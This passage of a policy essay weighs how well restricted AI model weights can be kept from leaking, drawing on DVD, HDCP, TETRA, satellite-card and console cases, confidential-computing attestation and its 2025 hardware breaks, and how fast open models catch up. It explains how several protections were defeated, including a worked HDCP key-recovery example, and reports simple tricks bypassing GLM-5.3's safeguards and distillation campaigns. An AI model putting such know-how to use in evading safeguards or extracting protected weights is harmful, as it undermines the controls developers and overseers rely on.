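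RSICC's rules are stricter than Meta's were for LLaMA. The centre says each licence covers one person for one approved purpose and ends when that person leaves the organisation named on it. It also checks organisations against government lists of barred parties. Its *Software Export Control Agreement* prohibits distribution to companies or citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises people who are not US citizens to request only the executable, which can be run but not easily read or changed.

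Very little is documented about unauthorised copies. In a Physics Forums thread, *How Did University of Tehran Researchers Gain Access to MCNP Software?*, a user asked how scientists in a barred country had come to use the program, but nobody there established the answer. The scientists may have had an illicit copy, or a colleague abroad may have run the calculations for them.

Copies of MCNP have probably leaked without anyone reporting it, so it would be generous to conclude that MCNP has held. Even if each of the 23,000 copies had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever leaking, independently of the others, the chance that none had leaked would be about 10%. Any leaks may also have spread slowly, since most people with a use for MCNP can get it legally and others have little reason to want it.

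Approved users can now run MCNP on a monitored cloud system instead of downloading it from RSICC, and the system's managers have tried to ensure that the program won't work on another computer if someone breaks in, FedScoop reported. UK Biobank similarly moved from downloads towards hosted access, but RSICC still gives out copies.

### Are weights more like code or more like a tool?

Microsoft lost parts of its most valuable code, the Windows source, at least twice, and neither leak is known to have caused a disaster. That is weak evidence that a leak of model weights would be survivable. The Windows code was incomplete, and Microsoft kept changing the product built from it, whereas weights are a finished product that works as soon as someone loads it into suitable software.

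| | Leaked source code | EternalBlue | Cracked Cobalt Strike | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the finder must do first | Study it and find a flaw, or build a program from it | Aim it at an unrepaired computer | Set up a server and break in somewhere | Load it on suitable hardware |
| What reduces its value | New versions of the product | Installing one repair | Better detection | Better models becoming public |
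| Can outsiders see its use? | Rarely | Often, in the attack itself | Often, from its servers | Rarely, if the user runs it privately |

In most respects, model weights resemble Cobalt Strike. Both are general tools that can be used for good or harm, and old copies of both keep working after the owner releases a new version. EternalBlue depended on a single flaw, so one patch could block it on any computer where the patch was installed, whereas a model that is good at finding flaws can be used to look for another. Weights may also be easier to use than Cobalt Strike, because the user can ask the model what to do next.

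A large model differs from an attack tool in the hardware it needs, which may have protected OPT-175B but protected LLaMA for only about a week. Like an attack tool, a stolen model gives the first person who runs it whatever harmful abilities it has, without the months of study that source code would require. This similarity doesn't in itself make a model dangerous. The leaked LLaMA did nothing comparable to WannaCry because it wasn't capable of it.

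Weights do resemble source code in one way. If a developer still offers the leaked model as a hosted service, attackers can search their own copy for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then try those inputs on the service. This takes skill, as it did for readers of the Windows code. The developer can make the attackers' findings less useful by updating the hosted model, much as Microsoft's customers could protect themselves from the 2004 attack on Internet Explorer by upgrading.

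## Keys and secrets inside products

A developer would need to trust recipients much less if it could send them weights they could run but not copy. Film studios, console makers and television companies have sold products roughly like this for decades, with the key hidden in a machine the customer can take apart.

Stronger encryption doesn't solve this problem. Encryption normally protects a message from people between the sender and the receiver, but here the receiver is the person the seller wants to keep out. The security specialist Schneier (1999) pointed out in *DVD Encryption Broken* that a computer playing a film must at some moment hold both the key and the unscrambled film, and a good enough programmer can find them there. He said the attacker would be stuck if decryption and display both happened inside hardware that nobody could open, but he called tamperproof hardware "largely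 a myth".

### DVDs

The film studios adopted CSS in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997. Hundreds of manufacturers held licences for CSS, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a U.S. District Court decision in New York. A licence cost about $9,200 in administrative fees and came with strict security requirements.

Each disc had its own key, which decrypted the film. The disc carried 409 copies of that key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player held a few player keys and used one of them to decrypt the matching copy. Every licensed player could therefore play every disc, but a single player key was also enough to decrypt every disc on sale.

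In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms extracted the CSS method and keys from a licensed player. Their program, DeCSS, went online on 6 October and gave the public a way to open DVDs about three years after the studios adopted CSS. It contained the player key of one licensee, Xing Technology, according to evidence in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), a decision of the California Court of Appeal. Messages quoted in the same decision show programmers discussing an earlier extraction in July, so somebody had the secret a few months before DeCSS was released.

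The studios could have left Xing's copy of the key off new discs, but this would have helped only briefly and would have stopped Xing's customers from playing new films. On 30 October, the programmer Stevenson (1999) reported in *More on CSS* "a deluge of playerkeys" after he showed how to work out more of them. Nine days later, Stevenson (1999) described in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* an attack that needed no player key, so replacing keys could no longer protect the discs. CSS keys were only 40 bits long because of American export rules, which left 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. A design flaw reduced the work to about 2²⁵, or 34 million, steps, and an ordinary computer of the time could find a disc's key in under 18 seconds.

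The industry's lawyers sent 66 letters in November 1999, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December the industry had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 countries that had displayed or linked to DeCSS. Protesters printed parts of the code on T-shirts. The studios won their case in New York, but the California appellate court rejected an injunction. DWW's *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful* explains that the court did so partly because the program had spread so widely that its contents had probably stopped being a trade secret. A developer that relied on trade-secret law to protect leaked weights could lose that protection if the weights spread widely.

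DVD sales kept growing for years. A studio can survive a lot of copying as long as most people keep buying, but that doesn't help a developer that withholds a model because a few users could do great harm with it.

The studios fixed the earlier system's obvious faults when they moved to AACS for the next generation of discs. AACS used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, and the studios could stop a player whose keys had leaked from playing later discs. In February 2007 a hacker published a key that opened all the discs released so far. The studios replaced it, but hackers reportedly had the new key about a week before the first discs that used it went on sale. Changing keys does little good if attackers can find each new one as fast as the owner issues it.

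### HDCP and its master key

HDCP protects the picture on the cable between a player and a television. Every device has its own private key, and the authority that issues the keys can blacklist a device whose key has leaked. But the authority calculates all the private keys from one secret table of 40 rows and 40 columns, using a calculation that is too simple to be secure.

Each device has a public list of 40 digits, half ones and half zeros, and a private list of 40 large numbers. When a player and a television connect, they exchange public lists. The player adds up the numbers in its private list at the positions where the television's public list has a one, and the television does the same with the player's public list. The authority made the private lists so that the two totals match. The devices use that total as a shared key to encrypt the picture.

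A table with two rows and two columns is enough to show the weakness. Suppose that its top row is 3, 5 and its bottom row is 5, 2. In this toy version the public numbers can be 1 or 2. To make a device's private numbers, the authority multiplies each row of the table by the device's public numbers and adds the results:

| Device | Public numbers | First private number | Second private number |
|---|---|---|---|
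| Player | 1, 1 | 3×1 + 5×1 = 8 | 5×1 + 2×1 = 7 |
| Television | 1, 2 | 3×1 + 5×2 = 13 | 5×1 + 2×2 = 9 |

The player combines its private numbers with the television's public ones and gets 8×1 + 7×2 = 22. The television combines its private numbers with the player's public ones and gets 13×1 + 9×1 = 22. The totals match, and someone who sees only the public numbers can't calculate them.

Now suppose that an attacker has opened both devices and read their private numbers. He doesn't know the top row of the table, so he calls it *a*, *b*. The first private number of each device gives him an equation:

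a + b = 8

a + 2b = 13

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 5, so a = 3. The second private numbers give him the bottom row in the same way. He can now calculate private numbers for any device, as the authority does. For a new device with public numbers 2 and 1, they are 3×2 + 5×1 = 11 and 5×2 + 2×1 = 12. When he connects this device to the player, the device calculates 11×1 + 12×1 = 23 and the player calculates 8×2 + 7×1 = 23. The results match, so the player accepts the device. If the authority blacklists it, he can make another.

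The attack works only if the television's public numbers are not a multiple of the player's. If they had been 2, 2, the television's private numbers would have been 16 and 14, twice the player's, and the attacker would have learned nothing new from them. The real table has 40 columns, so an attacker needs the private lists of 40 devices, none of which can be calculated from the others.

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published this attack in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. They calculated that a desktop computer could recover the table in a few seconds. In their trials, 40 randomly chosen devices were enough 29.5% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. An attacker could check whether a set of devices was enough before opening them, because devices give out their public lists freely. He might not have to open any devices at all.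 Crosby and colleagues wrote that the authority "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee", and a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

The designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switches of a chip, to keep it cheap. Crosby and colleagues thought standard, secure methods would fit in fewer than 30,000. In an earlier note on the flaw, Crosby had listed possible responses, including never issuing more than 39 sets of keys, and giving up, because anyone who can examine the hardware will defeat the protection anyway.

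The industry kept using HDCP. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), the computer scientist Ed Felten called publication of the table "virtually certain" within a few years. Someone posted it in September 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, said it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. In a 2024 talk, *The master key*, two people who call themselves segher and Wanda said they had derived the table from public sources and fairly cheap hardware.

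The key was published nine years after the recipe for the attack because few people had a use for it, not because the attack was difficult. A pirate could copy a film from the disc, where it takes up far less space than the uncompressed video on the cable. A news report quoted in Schneier (2010), *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, said that using the HDCP key would also require custom hardware, whereas a DVD could be decrypted with software alone. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, Felten expected consumers to notice little and manufacturers to keep taking licences. HDCP's record is therefore almost no evidence of how long protection of that quality would last on something people badly wanted.

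### Two secret ciphers

Companies have also tried to keep an encryption method itself secret while selling products that use it. Ron Rivest designed the cipher RC4 in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which licensed it to software makers without publishing it. In September 1994, someone anonymously posted the code to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. People with licensed software compared its output with that of the posted code and found that they matched. It is not publicly known whether the poster got the code from an insider or worked it out from a product.

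The ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard, stayed out of public view for about 28 years. The European standards body ETSI adopted TETRA in 1995, and most of the world's police forces came to use it. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see its four encryption algorithms, according to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue became the first to analyse them publicly.

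RC4 was easier to extract than TETRA's ciphers. Its code was short enough to fit in an email, and it was part of programs that thousands of programmers had on their own computers and could take apart with ordinary tools. TETRA's ciphers were inside specialised radios, and few hobbyists had any reason to study them. Still, Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) recounts how the Midnight Blue team bought a Motorola model on eBay, broke into its main processor, and from there worked out what its signal-processing chip was doing. Someone with the same skills and interest could presumably have done it years earlier.

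The secrecy had concealed a serious weakness. One of the ciphers, TEA1, shortens its 80-bit key to 32 bits, according to Urgent Communications' *ETSI dismisses claims of ‘backdoor’ vulnerabilities in TETRA standard*. An eavesdropper therefore has to try only about 4 billion keys, 281 trillion times fewer than for a full 80-bit key. Midnight Blue found that consumer hardware could do this in minutes.

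ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. It said that national security agencies had helped specify the standard and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier (2023) replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, "That's the very definition of a backdoor." Either way, the people who relied on the radios couldn't find out how weak the encryption was, even from independent experts.

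The researchers found the flaws in 2021 and warned governments and manufacturers through the Dutch cyber security centre before publication, according to CyberInsider (2023). They published the ciphers' code in August 2023. ETSI decided later that year to publish the algorithms itself.

TETRA's ciphers may not have stayed secret for the whole 28 years, since an intelligence service could have extracted them quietly. The secrecy did keep them from academics and hobbyists, who publish the flaws they find and so get them repaired.

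### Locks that lasted longer

Satellite television companies broadcast the same scrambled signal to everyone, and a plastic card in each subscriber's receiver holds the keys to unscramble it. The American company DirecTV launched in 1994, and pirates soon learned to alter its cards to unlock every channel. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used its broadcast signal to send instructions that disabled large numbers of altered cards. It also mailed subscribers new generations of cards and switched off the old ones.

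By about 2004 DirecTV relied on a card that nobody is publicly known to have broken, even though a student working for a copying firm had passed secret documents about the card's design to hacker websites in 2002. The documents showed how the card worked, but pirates also needed the keys inside it to make a working copy.

Replacing cards worked because subscribers pay for future programmes. A pirate who broke a card could watch only until the company replaced it, and then had to break the new one. Some pirates avoided this problem without breaking a card, by using one paid subscription to supply the constantly changing keys to many other receivers over the internet.

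Microsoft's Xbox One, a game console launched in 2013, lasted longer without new hardware. Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer, said in the conference talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that hackers had not managed this with the Xbox One in almost six years. His team had assumed that the owner would attack the machine with tools, so they designed it to treat data from the disk, and even from the memory chips, as possibly false.

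Microsoft could also replace nearly all of the console's software, and the keys changed with it. Someone who broke one version couldn't use that break to open the next, according to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of a conference talk. But Microsoft couldn't replace a small start-up program built permanently into the chip. In the talk, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated the first public break of this program, 12 years after the console's launch. He broke it by disturbing the chip's power supply at two precisely chosen moments. Microsoft can't repair the flaw in consoles it has already sold, but TechSpot thinks the practical threat may be limited because newer machines have largely replaced the Xbox One.

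The Xbox One also gave people fewer reasons to attack it. Hobbyists had usually broken consoles to run their own programs, but Microsoft provided a developer mode that let owners do this. Many of the console's games were also available for ordinary computers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 12 years was due to good engineering. Satellite pirates had an obvious motive and a large market, so DirecTV's last card is better evidence that a lock can resist determined attackers.

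Both companies kept their most important secrets in purpose-built chips rather than ordinary software, and both could change their other secrets after a break. An AI developer can also use purpose-built chips, but changing keys after a break does much less to protect weights, because an attacker who has decrypted the model once still has a complete copy.

### Weights that run only inside a protected chip

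Some processors can run a program in an area that even the computer's own administrator can't read. Intel and AMD sell such processors for servers, and Nvidia has offered a similar mode on the graphics processors that run AI models since its H100. A developer could encrypt a model's weights, send the file to an approved laboratory, and release the key only to a protected chip. To do this, it has to know what is at the other end of the line. The procedure for finding out is called attestation:

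1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it.

2. When the laboratory starts the developer's program, the chip calculates a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.

3. The chip signs a message that contains the digest and a fresh public key, which anyone can use to encrypt something that only the protected program can read.

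4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the digest against that of the approved program. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the fresh public key and sends it.

5. The program unlocks the weights inside the protected area and starts answering the laboratory's requests.

The chip can also store the key for later, which engineers call sealing. It encrypts the key with a second key derived from its built-in secret and the program's digest. After a restart, only the same program on the same chip can open the sealed key, because a different chip or an altered program would derive a different second key.

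All of this depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If a thief extracts it, he can use an ordinary computer to sign a false report that an approved program is running on a protected chip. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong, and send him the key to the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by sending keys only to chips it registered in advance, but the thief may work at the laboratory that owns one.

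In 2025 university researchers in Europe and the United States published three physical attacks on these protections: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each attack, they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory chips. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. Servers encrypt their memory, but the researchers could still learn or change enough to defeat the protection. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys from Intel processors, and TEE.fail showed that such keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

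Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks worked. Their general reply was that their products were not designed to resist someone who can tamper with the memory hardware, and that customers should keep their servers in secure buildings. This is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents cloud servers and mainly fears hackers, but it is less reassuring for a developer that wants protection from the building's owners.

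The Xbox One suggests that manufacturers could do better, since Microsoft planned for an attacker who could interfere with the console's memory. But checking everything read from memory slows a computer, and a large model occupies hundreds of gigabytes that the processors read over and over. A thief would also have more to gain from a leading model than the hobbyists who got free games from a broken console. Such a model is valuable enough for a government to spend millions on a laboratory to open one chip.

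How much the lock helps depends on what the person who wants a copy can reach:

| Who wants a copy | What he can reach | Does the lock help? |
|---|---|---|
| A careless or over-enthusiastic researcher | The program, through his own account | Yes, because he never has a readable file to upload or pass on |
| A student with a borrowed login | The same program | Yes against copying, but not against using the model |
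| A hacker who takes over the server from outside | Everything except the protected area | Usually, unless the chip or the approved program has a flaw |
| A technician with access to the machine room | The memory hardware | Not reliably, after the attacks of 2025 |
| A government that owns or seizes the server | Everything, with specialists and time | It may only delay him |

The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model apparently had ordinary access to a readable file, so a lock like this would probably have stopped both. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it stops nine leaks out of ten. With fifty recipients, a developer could then accept a yearly chance of a leak of about 1 in 240 from each, up from 1 in 2,400 in the earlier example. The remaining leaks would mostly be thefts by skilled people, who are more likely than an enthusiast to want the model for something harmful and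 to keep quiet about having it.

The lock also limits what the laboratory can do. If the approved program lets a researcher read any weight, he can read them all and assemble his own copy. Otherwise, he can run only the experiments the developer has allowed, much as with hosted access. The main advantage over hosted access is that the laboratory's data can stay in its building, which matters much more to a hospital that wants to use a model on patients' records than to a scientist who wants to study how the model works internally.

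## When outsiders build the same thing

Even a restriction that never leaked would not stop outsiders from building an equivalent. Its benefit therefore depends on how long that would take them and whether any of them wants to give the result away.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper describing it on 8 May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model on a free website, but only for noncommercial research, with a small daily quota and a short list of drug-like molecules to choose from. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised academics the code and weights within six months. On 11 November it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied and agreed not to pass them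 on.

By then outsiders had built rivals. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the paper, at first with a noncommercial licence for the weights. On 17 November, six days after DeepMind's release, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which anyone could use for any purpose. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described its version, Protenix, in January 2025. Noncommercial users thus waited four months for a generally available model, and everyone else waited a little over six.

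Outsiders built their versions quickly because DeepMind had withheld the weights but published the method. The paper's long supplement set out the model's calculations step by step, and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures.

Rivals matched AlphaFold 3 on a standard benchmark well before they matched it more broadly. Four months after AlphaFold 3 was published, Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of drug-like molecules correctly on that benchmark, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In FoldBench, a wider comparison by other researchers in 2025, AlphaFold 3 was still ahead on most tasks. It predicted roughly 73% of protein pairs correctly, while the open models got 66% to 69%. For antibodies and their targets, which matter a good deal in drug design, AlphaFold 3 got about 48% right and the best open model about 34%. Matching the model overall may have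 taken outsiders about 20 months, until early 2026, when ByteDance released a new version of Protenix that beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests.

The restriction on the weights appears to have held, since no unauthorised copy is publicly known after two years. AlphaFold 3 runs on a single data-centre processor, so its size can't explain this, though size may explain the same result for OPT-175B. The reason is probably low demand. Academics could get the weights by asking. Drug companies couldn't, but they had Boltz-1 and good legal reasons to avoid a stolen file. The restriction did give DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, some months with a better tool than its competitors had. But it had mostly failed to keep the capability from the public by the time DeepMind first handed out the weights.

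### GPT-3

OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but only through its API. It had eventually published GPT-2's weights, but it never published GPT-3's, and outsiders took much longer to build a replacement than DeepMind's critics did.

| Model | Months after GPT-3's API opened | Who could get the weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, from EleutherAI | 12 | Anyone | Similar to a much smaller version of GPT-3 |
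| Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs | 14 | Nobody outside | Similar size |
| OPT-175B, from Meta | 23 | Approved researchers | Designed to approximate it |
| BLOOM, from an international group | 25 | Anyone | Similar size, generally weaker in English |
| LLaMA, from Meta | 33 | Anyone, after the leak | Better on most tests |
| Llama 2, from Meta | 37 | Almost anyone | Better |

At least one company, Israel's AI21 Labs, had a model of GPT-3's size after 14 months, but it sold access and kept the weights private. The public first got a model clearly better than GPT-3 in the 33rd month, through a leak. Re-creating something undoes a restriction on it only if somebody publishes the result. If the few companies that publish strong models today stopped, the public would fall further behind, even though those companies' engineers would know as much as before.

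Money was another obstacle. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who trained on borrowed computers, and few organisations with enough hardware thought a giant language model was worth the expense in 2020. ChatGPT later changed their minds. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models within successive periods, because a benchmark that separates one year's models is too easy for the next year's. By its measure, open models took 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, and seven months to match GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. The open models that caught up were Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, respectively.

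### The lag at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as well on an index of many benchmarks and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

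The measured lag depends on when one measures it, because it grows by a day every day until the next open release. If another open model arrived 100 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, also 64 days behind, the lag would have climbed from 64 days to 164 in between and averaged 114. Epoch AI, a research institute, averages over every day and found a lag of four months for January to May 2026, slightly up from three months over the years before.

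Epoch AI's estimate of how long open models take to catch up depends on what counts as a match. Its scores are uncertain, so it treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But the margins of error overlap so widely that the two may be equally good. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

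The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. Developers can tune a model to published tests, on purpose or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This suggests that the usual figures understate how far behind open models are.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For closed models that length doubles about every 5.5 months, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, puts open models 4.4 months behind. The lag therefore corresponds to a factor of

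2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When a closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, an open model succeeds half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

A developer worried about hacking cares more about how far open models trail at hacking than about the average gap. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In July 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it trailed by almost seven months. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to hacking tests and placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

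| Measured by | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
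| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap to the best closed model is probably larger.

They also count back from the open model's release, but a developer deciding how well to guard its weights needs to count forward from the release of its own model. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by 4 November. If Anthropic had given Fable 5's weights to approved researchers and none had leaked them, the public would still have had an equivalent model, by this index, within 148 days. If someone would otherwise have leaked the weights after a week, as happened with LLaMA, preventing the leak would have delayed public access by about 141 days.

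### What a match costs

Re-creation is getting easier partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost

$100 million ÷ 6 ≈ $17 million after one year

$100 million ÷ 6² ≈ $2.8 million after two years

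The answer depends heavily on the rate. If the yearly gain were threefold, the figures would be $33 million and $11 million, so the two estimates would already differ by a factor of four after two years.

The calculation also implicitly assumes that the outsider knows the best current methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. It covers only the final training run, not the salaries, data and failed experiments that a newcomer would also have to pay for. It holds the price of computing constant, although newer chips would lower the bill and export controls might raise it for a Chinese company. It also treats models with equal benchmark scores as equally good.

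GPT-3 offers a rough check. Engineers estimate the calculations in a training run as 6 × the number of weights × the number of pieces of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion pieces, and Meta trained the second-smallest LLaMA, with 13 billion weights, on a trillion:

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

LLaMA-13B: 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²²

The smaller model beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests with about a quarter of the calculations. A sixfold yearly gain over the same 33 months would have let Meta use about 1/140 as many as GPT-3. But Meta trained a small model for unusually long to make it cheap to run, not to minimize training cost, and one pair of models can't overturn an estimate drawn from many. Moonshot's own figure is also lower than six. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source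 LLM* puts Kimi K3 at about 2.5 times the efficiency of the company's previous generation. It is probably safer to expect the cost of matching a model to fall by several times a year than to plan around a particular number.

### Distillation

Distillation can save an outsider some of this expense. The outsider sends many questions to the original model's public service and trains a new model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. This isn't a leak, since the outsider never obtains the weights, but the new model depends on the original in a way that Boltz-1 did not depend on AlphaFold 3.

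In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models.

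These volumes are small compared with the text used to train a large model. If each exchange held 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would amount to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion in a typical full training run. Nobody could build a leading model from that alone, but a small amount of good material at the end of training can have a large effect. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it showed that training much smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, gave them a good part of R1's ability. By that standard, 3.4 million exchanges could matter a lot, and 150,000 somewhat less.

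The accusing companies could count the traffic but couldn't see what the competitors did with it. The competitors may have used some of it to test a rival's product, as every developer does. The accusing companies also had reasons to stress distillation, since it makes foreign competitors look less capable and supports the case for export controls.

A later accusation is harder to assess. US science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Fable 5 appeared, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for at least part of that time. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot must have collected the outputs quickly and used them in the last stage of training, so distillation would explain some of the model's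 polish but not most of its ability.

### Equal scores and unequal skills

Supporters of restricted release can answer that outsiders have matched benchmarks but not necessarily the skills that make a model dangerous. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind on the general index when its weights came out. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious use of such a flaw is to run the attacker's own program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the leading closed models succeeded with 20 of the 41 on average.

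The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a competitor that trained on Claude's answers would have received few examples of it. The explanation is plausible but untested, and it assumes that Moonshot did distil Claude. If it is right, filtering a hosted model also limits what competitors can learn by distilling it.

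Kimi K3 could still do harm. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

The reply's larger weakness is that the gap in hacking soon narrowed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new open model could build complete attacks without human help. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. The researchers also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of the model's ability. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch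 Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

In biology, the gap may be even smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model the company released in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory know-how, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and two Chinese open models did about as well. Written questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work, so the result is weak evidence of what a user could actually make.

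Developers of open models can also choose not to re-create a dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training and compared the result with a version that had kept it, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
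|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor. Hacking skill overlaps heavily with programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. So Thinking Machines' concern that a capable model may work out material that was left out seems justified, at least for hacking.

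Outside tests of the released weights gave similar results. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concluded that the lag in hacking ability had stayed roughly the same since July, while the ability available to everyone had risen.

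Moonshot's restraint also doesn't bind anyone else. By Moonshot's own count, an open model from DeepSeek already solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so an attacker who wanted the skill could download that model instead. Anyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights can also train it further on the kind of material Moonshot left out. When several companies publish strong models, the public gets the dangerous skill from whichever company is least careful.

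## Restrictions meant to be temporary

A temporary restriction succeeds if it holds until the work it was meant to allow time for is finished. OpenAI tried one on a language model in 2019, and software companies routinely use them for newly discovered security flaws.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", a statement that ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes. The company was thinking of fake news, emails that impersonate somebody, and automated abuse on social media. It published the model in four sizes:

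| Month in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

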